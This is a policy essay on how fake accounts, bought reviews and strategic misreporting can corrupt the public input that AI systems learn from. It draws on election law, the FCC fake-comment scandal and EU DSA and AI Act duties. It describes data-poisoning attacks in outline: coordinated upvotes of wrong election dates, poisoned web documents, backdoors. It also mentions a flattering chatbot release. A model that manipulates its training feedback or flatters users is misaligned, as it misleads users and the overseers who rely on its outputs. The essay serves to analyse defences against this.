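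A developer can distinguish fake accounts from sincere people with unusual views only with more information, such as an identity check. If it knows that nearly all accounts are genuine, it can safely use a rule that gives small groups more influence. If it lets anyone take part anonymously, it needs a stricter rule, which will discount the input of more sincere people with unusual views. So a law that requires strong resistance to manipulation but forbids identity checks would mostly harm minorities, while one that requires identity checks would mostly harm people who lack papers or need to hide their identity.

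Resilience bounds disadvantage small communities most, because they hold down the scores of items with few ratings. A video in a rare language may score lower than an equally well-liked video in English because too few people speak the language to raise its score.

Under the group-aware consensus measure from Anthropic's consultation, a small minority's influence depends on how the software groups people. A statement with 90 and 80 percent support in two large groups scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and a small minority scattered across those groups hardly changes the score. If the software put that minority in a third group, where support was 10 percent, the score would fall to about 0.07 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1). The minority would then have something close to a veto, although nobody had changed their mind.

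Software that looks for coordinated accounts may also flag members of a church or a small language community because they sincerely behave alike. Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose 1 percent of a million accounts are fake, and the detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but flags 2 percent of the real accounts. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose when they flag an account and to have a process for dealing with mistakes.

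Some of these problems have partial remedies. A developer could recruit blind users and ask them separately about image descriptions, or let people choose longer descriptions, so that the majority doesn't decide for everyone. People who can't safely be identified are harder to protect. Some of Tournesol's users may face retaliation, for example for recommending a video that criticises their government. Partly for this reason, Hoang and colleagues let users rate videos privately, at half the usual weight.

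## What election law and similar rules teach

Election law bans fraud and requires a count that other people can check. It does not require a strategyproof voting rule, and it lets people vote tactically. It is therefore a good precedent for banning fake accounts and requiring audits, but a poor one for requiring developers to use a median.

### Who may vote, and how much a vote counts

An election office starts with a list of eligible people. Romania's register lists about 19 million voters, and the public broadly trusts it, according to *Romania, Repeat Presidential Election, 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), a report by ODIHR, Europe's main election observers. But even a trusted register leaves people out, as online identity checks do. ODIHR found that some citizens, particularly Roma, had trouble getting the identity documents they needed to vote.

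The law also limits how unequal votes can be. In 1960 Jefferson County, Alabama, had more than 600,000 people and Lowndes County had about 15,000, yet each elected one state senator. A resident of Lowndes therefore had about 41 times as much influence on the state senate. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state's legislative districts must have roughly equal populations.

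Giving each person equal weight would favour a limit on how many ratings one person can contribute to an AI system, since otherwise someone who rates 1,000 answers counts 1,000 times. It would not settle how to combine the ratings, because an average and a median can both treat everyone alike. Equal weight also does not suit every system, as doctors may deserve more say about medical answers. American elections have exceptions too. Wyoming elects as many US senators as California, which has far more people.

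### Fraud is a crime, but tactical voting is lawful

Under US federal law, people can go to prison for up to five years for knowingly registering with a false name or address, voting twice in a federal election, or paying or accepting payment to vote. The first two crimes resemble opening fake accounts. Vote buying, however, involves real voters who each vote once, so the ban on it is a precedent for a rule against secretly paying a thousand people to praise a product.

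The secret ballot also protects against vote buying, because buyers can't check how people voted. Community Notes gives up some of this protection by publishing contributors' ratings under pseudonyms, which would let someone who hires contributors check how they rated notes.

Tactical voting is legal. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely divided states with supporters of Al Gore in states where the result was not in doubt. Each would vote for the other's candidate, which helped Gore where he needed votes without reducing Nader's national total. California's secretary of state threatened to prosecute the operators of one site. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected these arrangements, which involved promises but no money.

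Legislators can do little to prevent tactical voting, because a secret ballot hides whether a vote was sincere and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem excludes most voting rules that would remove the incentive. But they can limit what tactical voters know. In the first round of Austria's 2016 presidential election, the second- and third-placed candidates were close. After early results came in from rural districts, supporters of the second-placed candidate urged people online not to vote for the third.

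Austria's Constitutional Court later annulled that year's runoff, partly because officials had given early results to selected journalists. The court objected to the officials' conduct, not to voters who used such information. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, also treats tactical voting as something to plan for in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It generally wants countries to repeat a vote only in the affected districts, except where voters who already know the other results might vote tactically.

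A developer could take similar precautions. If a consultation's organisers hid the running totals until it closed, participants would find it harder to work out which false answer would help them.

Election statutes do prescribe a voting rule, often in great detail, and supporters of a design mandate could cite this as a precedent. But the statutes prescribe a rule because the losers must accept the winner, which requires everyone to know the rule in advance. Legislatures don't choose these rules mainly for their resistance to misreporting. Many still give the seat to whoever gets the most votes, although this often rewards people for abandoning their favourite candidate. Legislators elected this way would have trouble explaining why a chatbot needs a strategyproof rule.

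### Standards for machines and risk-limiting audits

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires voting systems in federal elections to let voters check and correct their choices, and to produce a paper record that officials can audit. It also adopted an error limit, which in testing was one error per 500,000 ballot positions (places where a voter could mark the ballot). The limit is a performance standard because it leaves the machine's design to the manufacturer.

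The standard for voting machines works because testers know what is on the ballots they feed into the machine, so they can check its total. A regulator could test a model with fake ratings, but it would have no known correct answer for what a chatbot should say about a war.

Federal guidelines adopted in 2021 add a principle called software independence, which means that an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. The guidelines are voluntary unless a state requires them. Paper ballots make software independence possible because people can count them without trusting the machine.

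A risk-limiting audit uses the paper to check the announced winner. Suppose the machines report that Ana beat Ben by 60 percent to 40, and the state sets a risk limit of 5 percent. If Ben really won or tied, the audit must have at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly confirming Ana's victory. Officials draw ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1:

- For each ballot for Ana, they multiply the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.
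- For each ballot for Ben, they multiply it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.
- They stop when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5. The audit ends when the score first reaches 20, so in this case it ends by the 150th ballot. If the score never reaches 20, the officials keep drawing ballots and eventually count every one by hand.

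The method works because, in a tied election, each draw would be a fair bet, equally likely to raise or lower the score by 20 percent. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If Ben had won, the bets would be worse than fair and the chance would be smaller.

The number of ballots that a risk-limiting audit must check depends much more on the margin than on the size of the electorate. Confirming a 60–40 result takes about 150 ballots in either a large city or a whole state, while a 51–49 result takes about 15,000. Colorado began using these audits statewide in 2017.

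An auditor could sample public input too. Suppose a developer says that fewer than 1 percent of its raters are fake accounts. The auditor picks 300 accounts at random and investigates each one. If 1 percent or more of the accounts were fake, the chance of finding none in the sample would be at most about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Three hundred investigations are manageable even if the system has a million raters, and the test works whether the developer combines ratings by average or by median.

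The number to check must still be chosen carefully, because in an experiment by Hillel and colleagues, about 1 percent of the ratings was enough to make a model pick false financial headlines. The investigations would also be less conclusive than examining a paper ballot, because a well-run fake account may pass as real.

A risk-limiting audit checks whether machines counted the paper ballots correctly, but not whether eligible people filled them in. If somebody has stuffed the ballot boxes, the audit will confirm a result that includes the fake ballots. Election officials therefore need both a voter register and an audit, and a law on public input would need an equivalent of each.

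### Romania's annulled election

Courts can annul an election if these protections fail. Romania's Constitutional Court did so in 2024, although nobody had shown that the count was wrong.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, averaged about 5 percent in polls for Romania's 2024 presidential election, according to OSW's *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024). On November 24 he won the first round with 22.94 percent, more than 2 million votes. After a losing candidate complained, the Constitutional Court ordered a recount, and on December 2 it validated the result. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On December 6, two days before the runoff and with voting under way, the court unanimously annulled the entire election.

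The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) sets out the Romanian court's reasons. The judges found that social media algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate through material that lacked the labels election law required, and that his manipulative use of digital technologies and AI had put his rivals at a disadvantage. He had also declared that he spent nothing, which they found impossible to reconcile with the size of his campaign. They concluded that these violations had distorted the vote.

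The court thought somebody had manipulated what voters believed, and none of these reasons concerns the ballots. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) explains that the partial recount produced no evidence of fraud. Nobody has shown that ineligible people voted or that officials miscounted the votes.

Effects on voters' opinions are much harder to measure than extra votes. If 5,000 people vote twice in an election with a margin of 20,000, the extra votes can't have changed the winner. No similar calculation shows how many of Georgescu's voters would have chosen someone else if his videos had carried the right labels. The Venice Commission says that a court may annul an election if irregularities were significant enough that they may have influenced the outcome. It doesn't require proof that they did, because it considers that standard too high. But because effects on opinion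 are so hard to quantify, it wants judges to identify the violations and evidence precisely, and not to rely on classified intelligence alone.

Neither the commission nor the European Court of Human Rights decided whether the Romanian ruling annulling the election was justified. The European court rejected Georgescu's case mainly because the right to free elections in the European Convention covers elections to legislatures, and Romania's president isn't part of one.

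Better evidence of an organised campaign appeared nine months after the court annulled the election. In September 2025, prosecutors described a Russian-linked network with more than 2,000 Facebook pages, AI-generated content and copies of trusted news sites, according to the Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania’s annulled election*. Dumitrescu records in *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says* that President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election, said the authorities had no proof of Russian interference through advertising until the prosecutors' report.

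The prosecutors' report doesn't show how many votes the network changed, or whether a remedy less drastic than annulling the election would have been enough. Georgescu also appealed to people who felt shut out of the economy and distrusted the established parties. Elena Lasconi, who came second, also ran against the political establishment, and no one attributes her votes to Russia.

Many Romanians never accepted the ruling. Lasconi, who lost her place in the runoff, called it "trampling on democracy", and in a poll soon afterwards, 62 percent of respondents thought the decision was bad. In an interview two years later, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, described the annulment as a black stain on its history (Novacovici and Hera, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*, 2026). Simina Tănăsescu, the court's current president, says the ruling drew the world's attention to the risks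 of digital technologies and AI (ACTMedia, *Constitutional Court's head*, 2026).

Dan promised a full report on the affair but had not published one by the second anniversary. Elbers (2026), in *2024*, a newsletter about Romania, says Dan may drop it. In November 2026 Dan said the annulment did not legally rest on Russian interference, then clarified within hours that Russia had still tried to manipulate the election.

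Repeating the election didn't end the manipulation. ODIHR found widespread inauthentic behaviour online in May 2025, some of it by the candidates. After George Simion lost to Dan, he asked the court to annul that result too, "for exactly the same reasons" (IntelliNews, *Romania’s Constitutional Court rejects request to annul presidential election*), and the court refused. Once a court has annulled one election because of what voters saw online, losing candidates have a reason to ask it to annul others.

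AI systems face the same kind of manipulation when propaganda persuades real people, who then sincerely downvote accurate answers. Identity checks won't help because the people are real, and a median will reflect what most of them now think. A law that let regulators discard sincere ratings because someone had misled the raters would give officials even more power than the Romanian court used.

But the Romanian campaign also involved an earlier count. TikTok's software tallies views and likes to learn which videos to recommend. If coordinated accounts inflated those numbers, they attacked an AI system's public input, and better protection at that stage could have limited the damage before anyone voted. The EU has an open case on whether TikTok did enough.

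Cancelling an election also does more harm than withdrawing a chatbot, because it throws out valid votes, millions of them in Romania's case. A regulator could therefore reasonably order a developer to remove suspicious ratings on weaker evidence than a court should need to cancel an election. The regulator would still have to publish enough of that evidence for others to check.

### Eighteen million fake comments

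A public consultation resembles AI training more closely than an election does, because the organiser asks for people's views without promising to follow the majority. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consulted the public on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

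The broadband industry, which wanted the repeal, funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fakes. A 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million, and the rest came from unknown sources, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021) notes that the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million hiring companies to run its campaign. That is about 49 cents per fake comment.

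The two methods would have needed different defences. The student used invented names, so a check against a list of real people could have caught most of his comments. Law & Crime reports that the industry's contractors used the names and personal details of real people who hadn't agreed to it. Their comments would have passed that check. To stop them, the FCC would have had to contact the supposed authors or make them log in.

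Three of the contractors, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, more than three years after the FCC repealed the rules. The attorney general found that the broadband companies had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that they directly knew about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The companies that wanted the comments therefore escaped punishment. A ban on manipulating AI systems would let sponsors escape in the same way if it covered only those who knew their contractors were cheating.

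*An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Administrative Procedure Act typically requires agencies to invite comments on a proposed regulation, consider them and respond. The comments aren't votes, so if a million people send the same objection, the agency needs to answer it only once and may still adopt the regulation.

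Fake commenters can do little to sway an agency that follows this approach strictly, because it ignores how many people hold a view, as do the voting rules that withstand unlimited fake accounts. But ordinary people can lose influence even when nobody cheats. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that regulators tend to discount comments about values in favour of detailed technical ones, often from industry.

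Fake comments are also becoming harder to recognise. The Brennan Center points out that investigators noticed the 2017 fraud because hundreds of thousands of comments were suspiciously similar, and AI can now avoid that similarity. In a 2020 experiment, researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by people and half by the early language model GPT-3. On three of six issues, the legislators answered both kinds equally often. On the other three, they answered the AI's emails only 2 percent less often on average.

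Panditharatne and colleagues would let agencies disregard comments that impersonate someone or come from bots. They would also have agencies consult people in ways that are harder to fake, such as town halls and surveys of randomly chosen addresses. These proposals guard against fake input but leave open how the agency weighs the input it accepts. OpenAI and Anthropic recruited participants for their own consultations, and a law could encourage other developers to do the same when they consult the public.

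### Fake reviews

The law on online reviews comes closest to regulating public input to AI systems, since shops and search engines use star ratings to decide what to recommend. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule issued in August 2024 forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including fake reviews written by AI. The rule also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or buying fake followers and views to make a business look more influential.

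For many of these practices, the FTC can penalise a business that should have known about the fraud, even without proof that it did. A similar test might have covered the broadband companies. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. But a website that merely hosts other people's reviews is generally not liable for fake ones, so the rule mostly resembles the ban on manipulators described at the start.

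The European Union also bans fake reviews, and since May 2022 it has required traders that show reviews to tell consumers whether and how they make sure that the reviewers bought or used the product. A site can comply by saying that it doesn't check, but if it claims that its reviews come from real customers, it must take reasonable and proportionate steps to verify that. A similar rule might require AI developers to state whether they limit each person to one account, without requiring them to set that limit.

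In both laws, legislators chose to regulate who supplies the ratings and what a site says about them. Neither law specifies how the site must combine the ratings, even though this public input is just a list of stars and taking a median would be easy.

There is little evidence of how well either law works. Before the EU duty took effect, the European Commission and national authorities checked 223 websites and could not confirm that 144 of them did enough to ensure that reviews were genuine. A fair test of the duty would require checking the same sites again. In the United States, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, but that is weak evidence of whether fake reviews have become rarer.

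The evidence is better on what sites can do themselves. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. The products' ratings rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, disappointed customers left more one-star reviews and the ratings fell. When Amazon temporarily deleted far more reviews than usual, sales of the manipulated products dropped. Amazon could do this without suing thousands of sellers, many of them abroad, which suggests that a duty on the company that collects the input may achieve more than a ban on faking it.

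## What EU law already requires

EU law already requires the largest platforms and search engines to examine how fake accounts and automated manipulation affect their services. From December 2027, it will also require developers of some AI systems to guard against data poisoning. But it doesn't prescribe an aggregation rule or set a limit on manipulation, and it doesn't cover many systems that learn from the public.

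Nearly all of these duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online services, and the AI Act, which covers AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. The AI Act also bans certain AI systems that manipulate people, but the ban does not cover attempts to manipulate an AI system. Neither law punishes the people who run fake accounts.

### What the largest services must do

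The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission has designated them. Under Article 34 of the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) approved, each of these services must assess its "systemic risks" every year. It must also do so before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which fall into four groups:

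- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression, media pluralism and consumer protection
- harm to public debate, elections or public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being

The assessment must cover how intentional manipulation affects these risks, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of the service. A fake-account attack clearly qualifies. Strategic misreporting is harder to classify, because people who lie about their preferences under their own names aren't using fake accounts or software. A regulator could still argue that this is intentional manipulation, since Article 34 gives inauthentic use only as an example.

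Under Article 34, manipulation matters only if it makes one of the four kinds of systemic risk worse. If 1,000 fake accounts make a post with a false polling date look popular, the platform must take that into account. If the same accounts push a song up a playlist, the platform could reasonably conclude that this poses no systemic risk. Election law is stricter, because voting twice is a crime even if it doesn't affect the result.

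Services must also consider the design of their algorithms, their data practices, and differences between regions and languages. Language differences would matter in a case like Latvia's, where AI assistants cited hostile sources far more often in Russian than in Latvian. An assessment based only on the overall average would hide most of that difference.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists eleven kinds, such as redesigning the service or testing and adapting its algorithms, but only as measures that a service "may" take. A platform could therefore switch from an average to a median, check identities or limit new accounts, as long as its choice worked and respected users' rights.

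Under Article 37, each service pays for an independent audit every year. The auditors must have access to all relevant data and premises, and the same firm can't audit a service for more than ten years in a row. The auditors' opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it isn't fully positive, the service has a month to explain how it will carry out their recommendations or why it won't. An auditor could therefore recommend a limit on votes from new accounts, but the service could refuse if it gave its reasons and described any alternative measures.

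These are process duties. The DSA comes closer to a design mandate in Article 38, which requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user. This rule protects privacy and choice but may not make the system any harder to manipulate. A platform could comply by offering a feed of the most popular posts, and fake likes would then affect what every user of that feed saw.

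### What the official guidance adds

Article 35 also allows the Commission to recommend measures against particular risks. In March 2024 it issued election guidelines that advise services to detect and disrupt fake accounts, bot networks and other deceptive use that threatens a vote. They also advise services with generative AI features to base election information on reliable sources where possible. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission expects a service that doesn't follow them to show that its own measures work equally well.

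The code of conduct on disinformation is more specific about manipulation, with commitments that cover fake accounts, bot-driven amplification, bought engagement and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, quotes the Commission's view that complying with the code may count as an appropriate measure under Article 35. If a very large service signs the code, its auditors must also check whether it keeps its commitments.

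Signing the code is voluntary, and Twitter, now X, withdrew in 2023. The code also concentrates on disinformation, mainly the political kind. A hotel chain that buys fake praise for its rooms is manipulating public input, but it isn't necessarily spreading disinformation of that kind.

In July 2026 the Board published its second annual report on systemic risks, which draws on the risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines. Both the companies and civil society groups named foreign interference, including coordinated inauthentic behaviour, as a risk to public debate and elections, and they included behaviour outside the platform. This matters for search engines because someone who builds 200 disguised websites to influence search results may never open an account with the search engine.

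Some civil society groups told the Board that AI chatbots can be manipulated. One of them, Democracy Reporting International, also found that chatbots gave false information about candidates and voting rules in answer to ordinary questions, so a chatbot can mislead voters even when no one has manipulated it.

The Board's report also lists measures that companies say they take. Several share data with other platforms to detect coordinated accounts, and some online marketplaces use software to find fake reviews. Some companies try to keep illegal or prohibited content out of the data they use to train their algorithms, but a filter for such content wouldn't catch a thousand polite, false reviews.

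None of these measures sets a minimum standard. The Board states that its report is not guidance on compliance, and it doesn't describe any of the measures as good practice. It also warns that speech doesn't count as harm to public debate merely because it is unpleasant or controversial. A platform therefore couldn't justify discounting one party's supporters on the grounds that they all vote the same way.

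### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

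Reddit's designation under the DSA matters too, because AI developers have used its votes to build a filter for training data. Reddit will have to consider how fake votes affect systemic risks from its own service. This duty probably doesn't require Reddit to protect an AI developer who copies the votes and uses them elsewhere, although the DSA does cover risks from "the use made" of a service.

ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the DSA because it lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, more than three times the DSA's threshold for designation. But they point out that ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, and that the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". This leaves open whether OpenAI must assess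 only the search function or also the chatbot, the model behind it and the model's training.

On the narrow reading, the duties cover only how ChatGPT finds, ranks and cites web pages. The Commission's treatment of Snapchat gives this reading some support, because it based Snapchat's designation on its social network, not its private messaging. OpenAI could similarly argue that the duties don't cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching, because those answers aren't search results.

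The wider reading relies on Article 34's requirement that services assess risks from their "related systems, including algorithmic systems". Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, examined this phrase after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on X. The DSA doesn't define a related system. But under one of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law), services should consider all relevant algorithms and how they collect and use data. Yaşar concludes that Grok may well be a related system of X, since users can open it and post its images within X. If so, X must assess risks from the model as well as from the posts.

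Yaşar also thinks the question is still uncertain, because the DSA's drafters were mainly concerned with what users post, not with what a service itself generates. Vermeulen and Lemoine say ChatGPT's chat function is arguably a related system of its search function. They contend that even if it isn't, OpenAI's assessment should cover training data, because a model's design and training affect how reliable its answers are.

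That argument seems strong for answers that use search. The same model reads the web pages and writes the answer, so a model trained on planted text could misread a good page. An assessor who checked only the list of pages would miss this. The argument is weaker for answers written without search, because the Commission designated a search engine.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect in July 2026, supports the wider reading. One of its recitals describes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that qualify as very large search engines or are embedded in them. This would make little sense if the DSA applied only to a chatbot's search tool. But a recital can't create a duty by itself, and this one refers to AI systems,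 while the AI Act has separate rules for the models inside them.

Yaşar explains that when a very capable model is part of a designated service, the AI Act presumes that the DSA's rules address its systemic risks, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. If the narrow reading of the DSA is correct, more of the risks from ChatGPT's training would fall under the AI Act.

The Commission can also ask a designated service to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. On the wider reading, it could ask OpenAI how much weight it gives users' ratings in training. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

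### The AI Act and data poisoning

The AI Act mentions data poisoning by name in Article 15, but that article applies only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's summary, these include AI for recruitment, education, credit checks, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Ordinary chatbots and programs that recommend videos aren't high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the systems' weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data.

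These words leave gaps when the data comes from the public. Suppose recruiters rate the candidates that a hiring tool suggests, and the tool learns from their ratings. If an outsider hacks the database and changes the ratings, Article 15 clearly applies. But a recruitment agency might use its own valid accounts to give all its candidates top ratings. The agency has permission to rate candidates, so it may not be an "unauthorised" third party. A court could decide that nobody authorised the agency to submit false ratings, or that the passage on data poisoning covers the attack whoever carries it out. Either reading seems reasonable, but the text doesn't settle whether Article 15 applies.

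Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one cause of changes in the data a model receives. In the hiring example, employers mostly hire people the tool recommends, and the tool then learns from who was hired, so its early mistakes can seem correct. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that outputs that may be biased will affect later inputs.

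This duty could also limit manipulation. If the agency's false ratings move its candidates to the top of the list, more employers will see and hire them, and the tool will treat those hires as further evidence in their favour. A developer could weaken this loop by sometimes showing candidates in random order. The false ratings would still have some effect, but employers' genuine hiring decisions would magnify it less.

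Article 15 is a little like a performance standard because it describes the result a system must achieve. But it gives no figure, so developers and regulators must decide how much resistance is "appropriate". European standards bodies are writing technical standards that could supply the figures, and a developer that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the law. A standard might, for example, require a hiring tool to give nearly the same rankings after a tester has falsified 1 percent of its ratings.

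A developer may also be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. A high-risk system that meets those requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Because general product security won't necessarily protect a system from false ratings, much will depend on what these declarations cover.

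### The most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the threshold is under review. A capable model can fall well below that threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the larger version of Olmo 3, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about an eighth of the threshold.

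Developers above the threshold must test their models against attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's "development", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) adds duties to report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

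The duty to assess risks from development is a better fit for manipulation than the cybersecurity duty, because collecting web text is part of developing a model. The recital that explains the cybersecurity duty is mainly about leaked or stolen models, unauthorised access and cyberattacks, but someone can post 250 poisoned documents on a public website without breaking into anything.

That duty also depends on how serious the effect would be. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A backdoor that made many companies' software insecure might well qualify, but a slight preference for one hotel chain probably wouldn't, even if the chain had used thousands of fake accounts to create it.

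### When the duties apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates. The amendment didn't delay the cybersecurity duty for the most capable models. That duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
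| DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 37 | Services designated earlier, such as X | Now |
| DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 37 | ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox | By January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |

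The high-risk rules don't apply to a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2, 2027, unless someone later substantially modifies it. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 could therefore keep learning from unprotected ratings for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. The Commission will therefore supervise ChatGPT under both laws. But it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

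### A chatbot tuned on user votes

Suppose 1,000 fake accounts upvote ChatGPT answers that give the wrong date for an election, and OpenAI trains its next model on the votes. From January 2027, the DSA will require OpenAI to consider this attack if the wrong date could appear in answers that use search. If it could appear only in answers without search, OpenAI will have this duty only under the wider reading of the DSA. Either way, OpenAI could choose its own remedy, such as removing coordinated votes, giving all votes less weight or not using them at all.

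If the DSA's strictest duties had applied to ChatGPT in April 2025, the law might have done more about the flattering version that OpenAI released that month. Article 34 covers risks from a service's own design as well as manipulation by outsiders, and these include serious harm to mental well-being. On the wider reading, OpenAI would have had to assess the new reward signal before release if the signal was likely to have a critical impact on that risk.

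Article 55 of the AI Act already applies to OpenAI's largest models. It would require the company to deal with the election attack if the effect was serious enough to count as a systemic risk. Article 15 would apply only if somebody used the chatbot for a high-risk purpose such as ranking job applicants.

A smaller company's chatbot could fall outside all these duties. Articles 34 and 55 don't cover a chatbot that has 3 million users in the EU and runs on a model well below the threshold, and Article 15 doesn't apply to general conversation. A company that trained its own general-purpose model would have to publish a summary of its training content, but that wouldn't require it to limit each person's votes. If the company built its chatbot on a larger developer's model, Article 55 would normally apply to the larger developer, which may never see the votes.

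### A platform's note-ranking system

Community Notes is the clearest of the three cases, because X is a very large platform and the software that ranks notes is one of its algorithmic systems. If ten fake accounts can suppress a correction to a false claim about an election, X must consider that in its risk assessment and take reasonable measures against it. The duty covers only risks in the EU, so it would not apply to a similar programme that ran only in the United States.

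Community notes can also count as a protective measure. The Board's report lists them among the ways platforms try to limit misleading information. A platform that relies on them for this purpose must be able to show that they are effective. Since most notes on X never appear and many others appear late, an auditor could ask whether they protect the public well enough, as well as whether fake accounts can manipulate them.

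Neither question has a fixed answer in the DSA. An auditor could reasonably expect X to keep its check against randomly requested ratings, which makes an attack far harder. But Article 35 doesn't specify how hard an attack must be.

The AI Act adds very little here, because ranking notes isn't a high-risk use and the ranking software isn't a general-purpose model. If a forum with 5 million European users copied X's published code without its later safeguards, neither Article 34 of the Digital Services Act nor Article 15 of the AI Act would apply.

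### A city's consultation tool

Suppose a city of 300,000 people asks its residents whether to close the centre to cars. The residents propose statements and vote on them online, and an AI tool groups the voters, ranks the statements and writes a summary for the council. A car park operator uses fake accounts to cast 5,000 votes against the closure.

Neither the DSA's risk duties nor Article 15 of the AI Act would require anyone to look for those votes. The site has far fewer than 45 million users, and summarising a consultation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the tool relies on a very capable model, Article 55 applies to the model's developer, but it doesn't regulate how the city counts votes. National laws on fraud or public consultations might help, depending on the country.

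The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or if its purpose is to influence how people vote in an election or referendum. If the city used a tool to help decide who received housing support, that tool might therefore have to meet Article 15's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 would not apply to a tool that only summarised opinions about a car ban, even if the council always followed the summary's recommendations.

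The comparison with an election is much closer here than for ChatGPT. A strict duty would also be easier to meet, because many European cities already keep a register of residents. They could use it to limit each person to one vote without building the new identity system that a global chatbot would need.

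## Whether a mandate could be enforced

A regulator could enforce a limit on how far fake ratings can move a star rating, because it can add some and measure the change. A language model has no single score, so the regulator would need indirect tests, which providers could game. The EU's experience so far suggests that regulators can assess how an algorithm works, but slowly. Neither of the first two fines under the Digital Services Act was for failing to stop coordinated manipulation.

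### Testing a limit on hotel ratings

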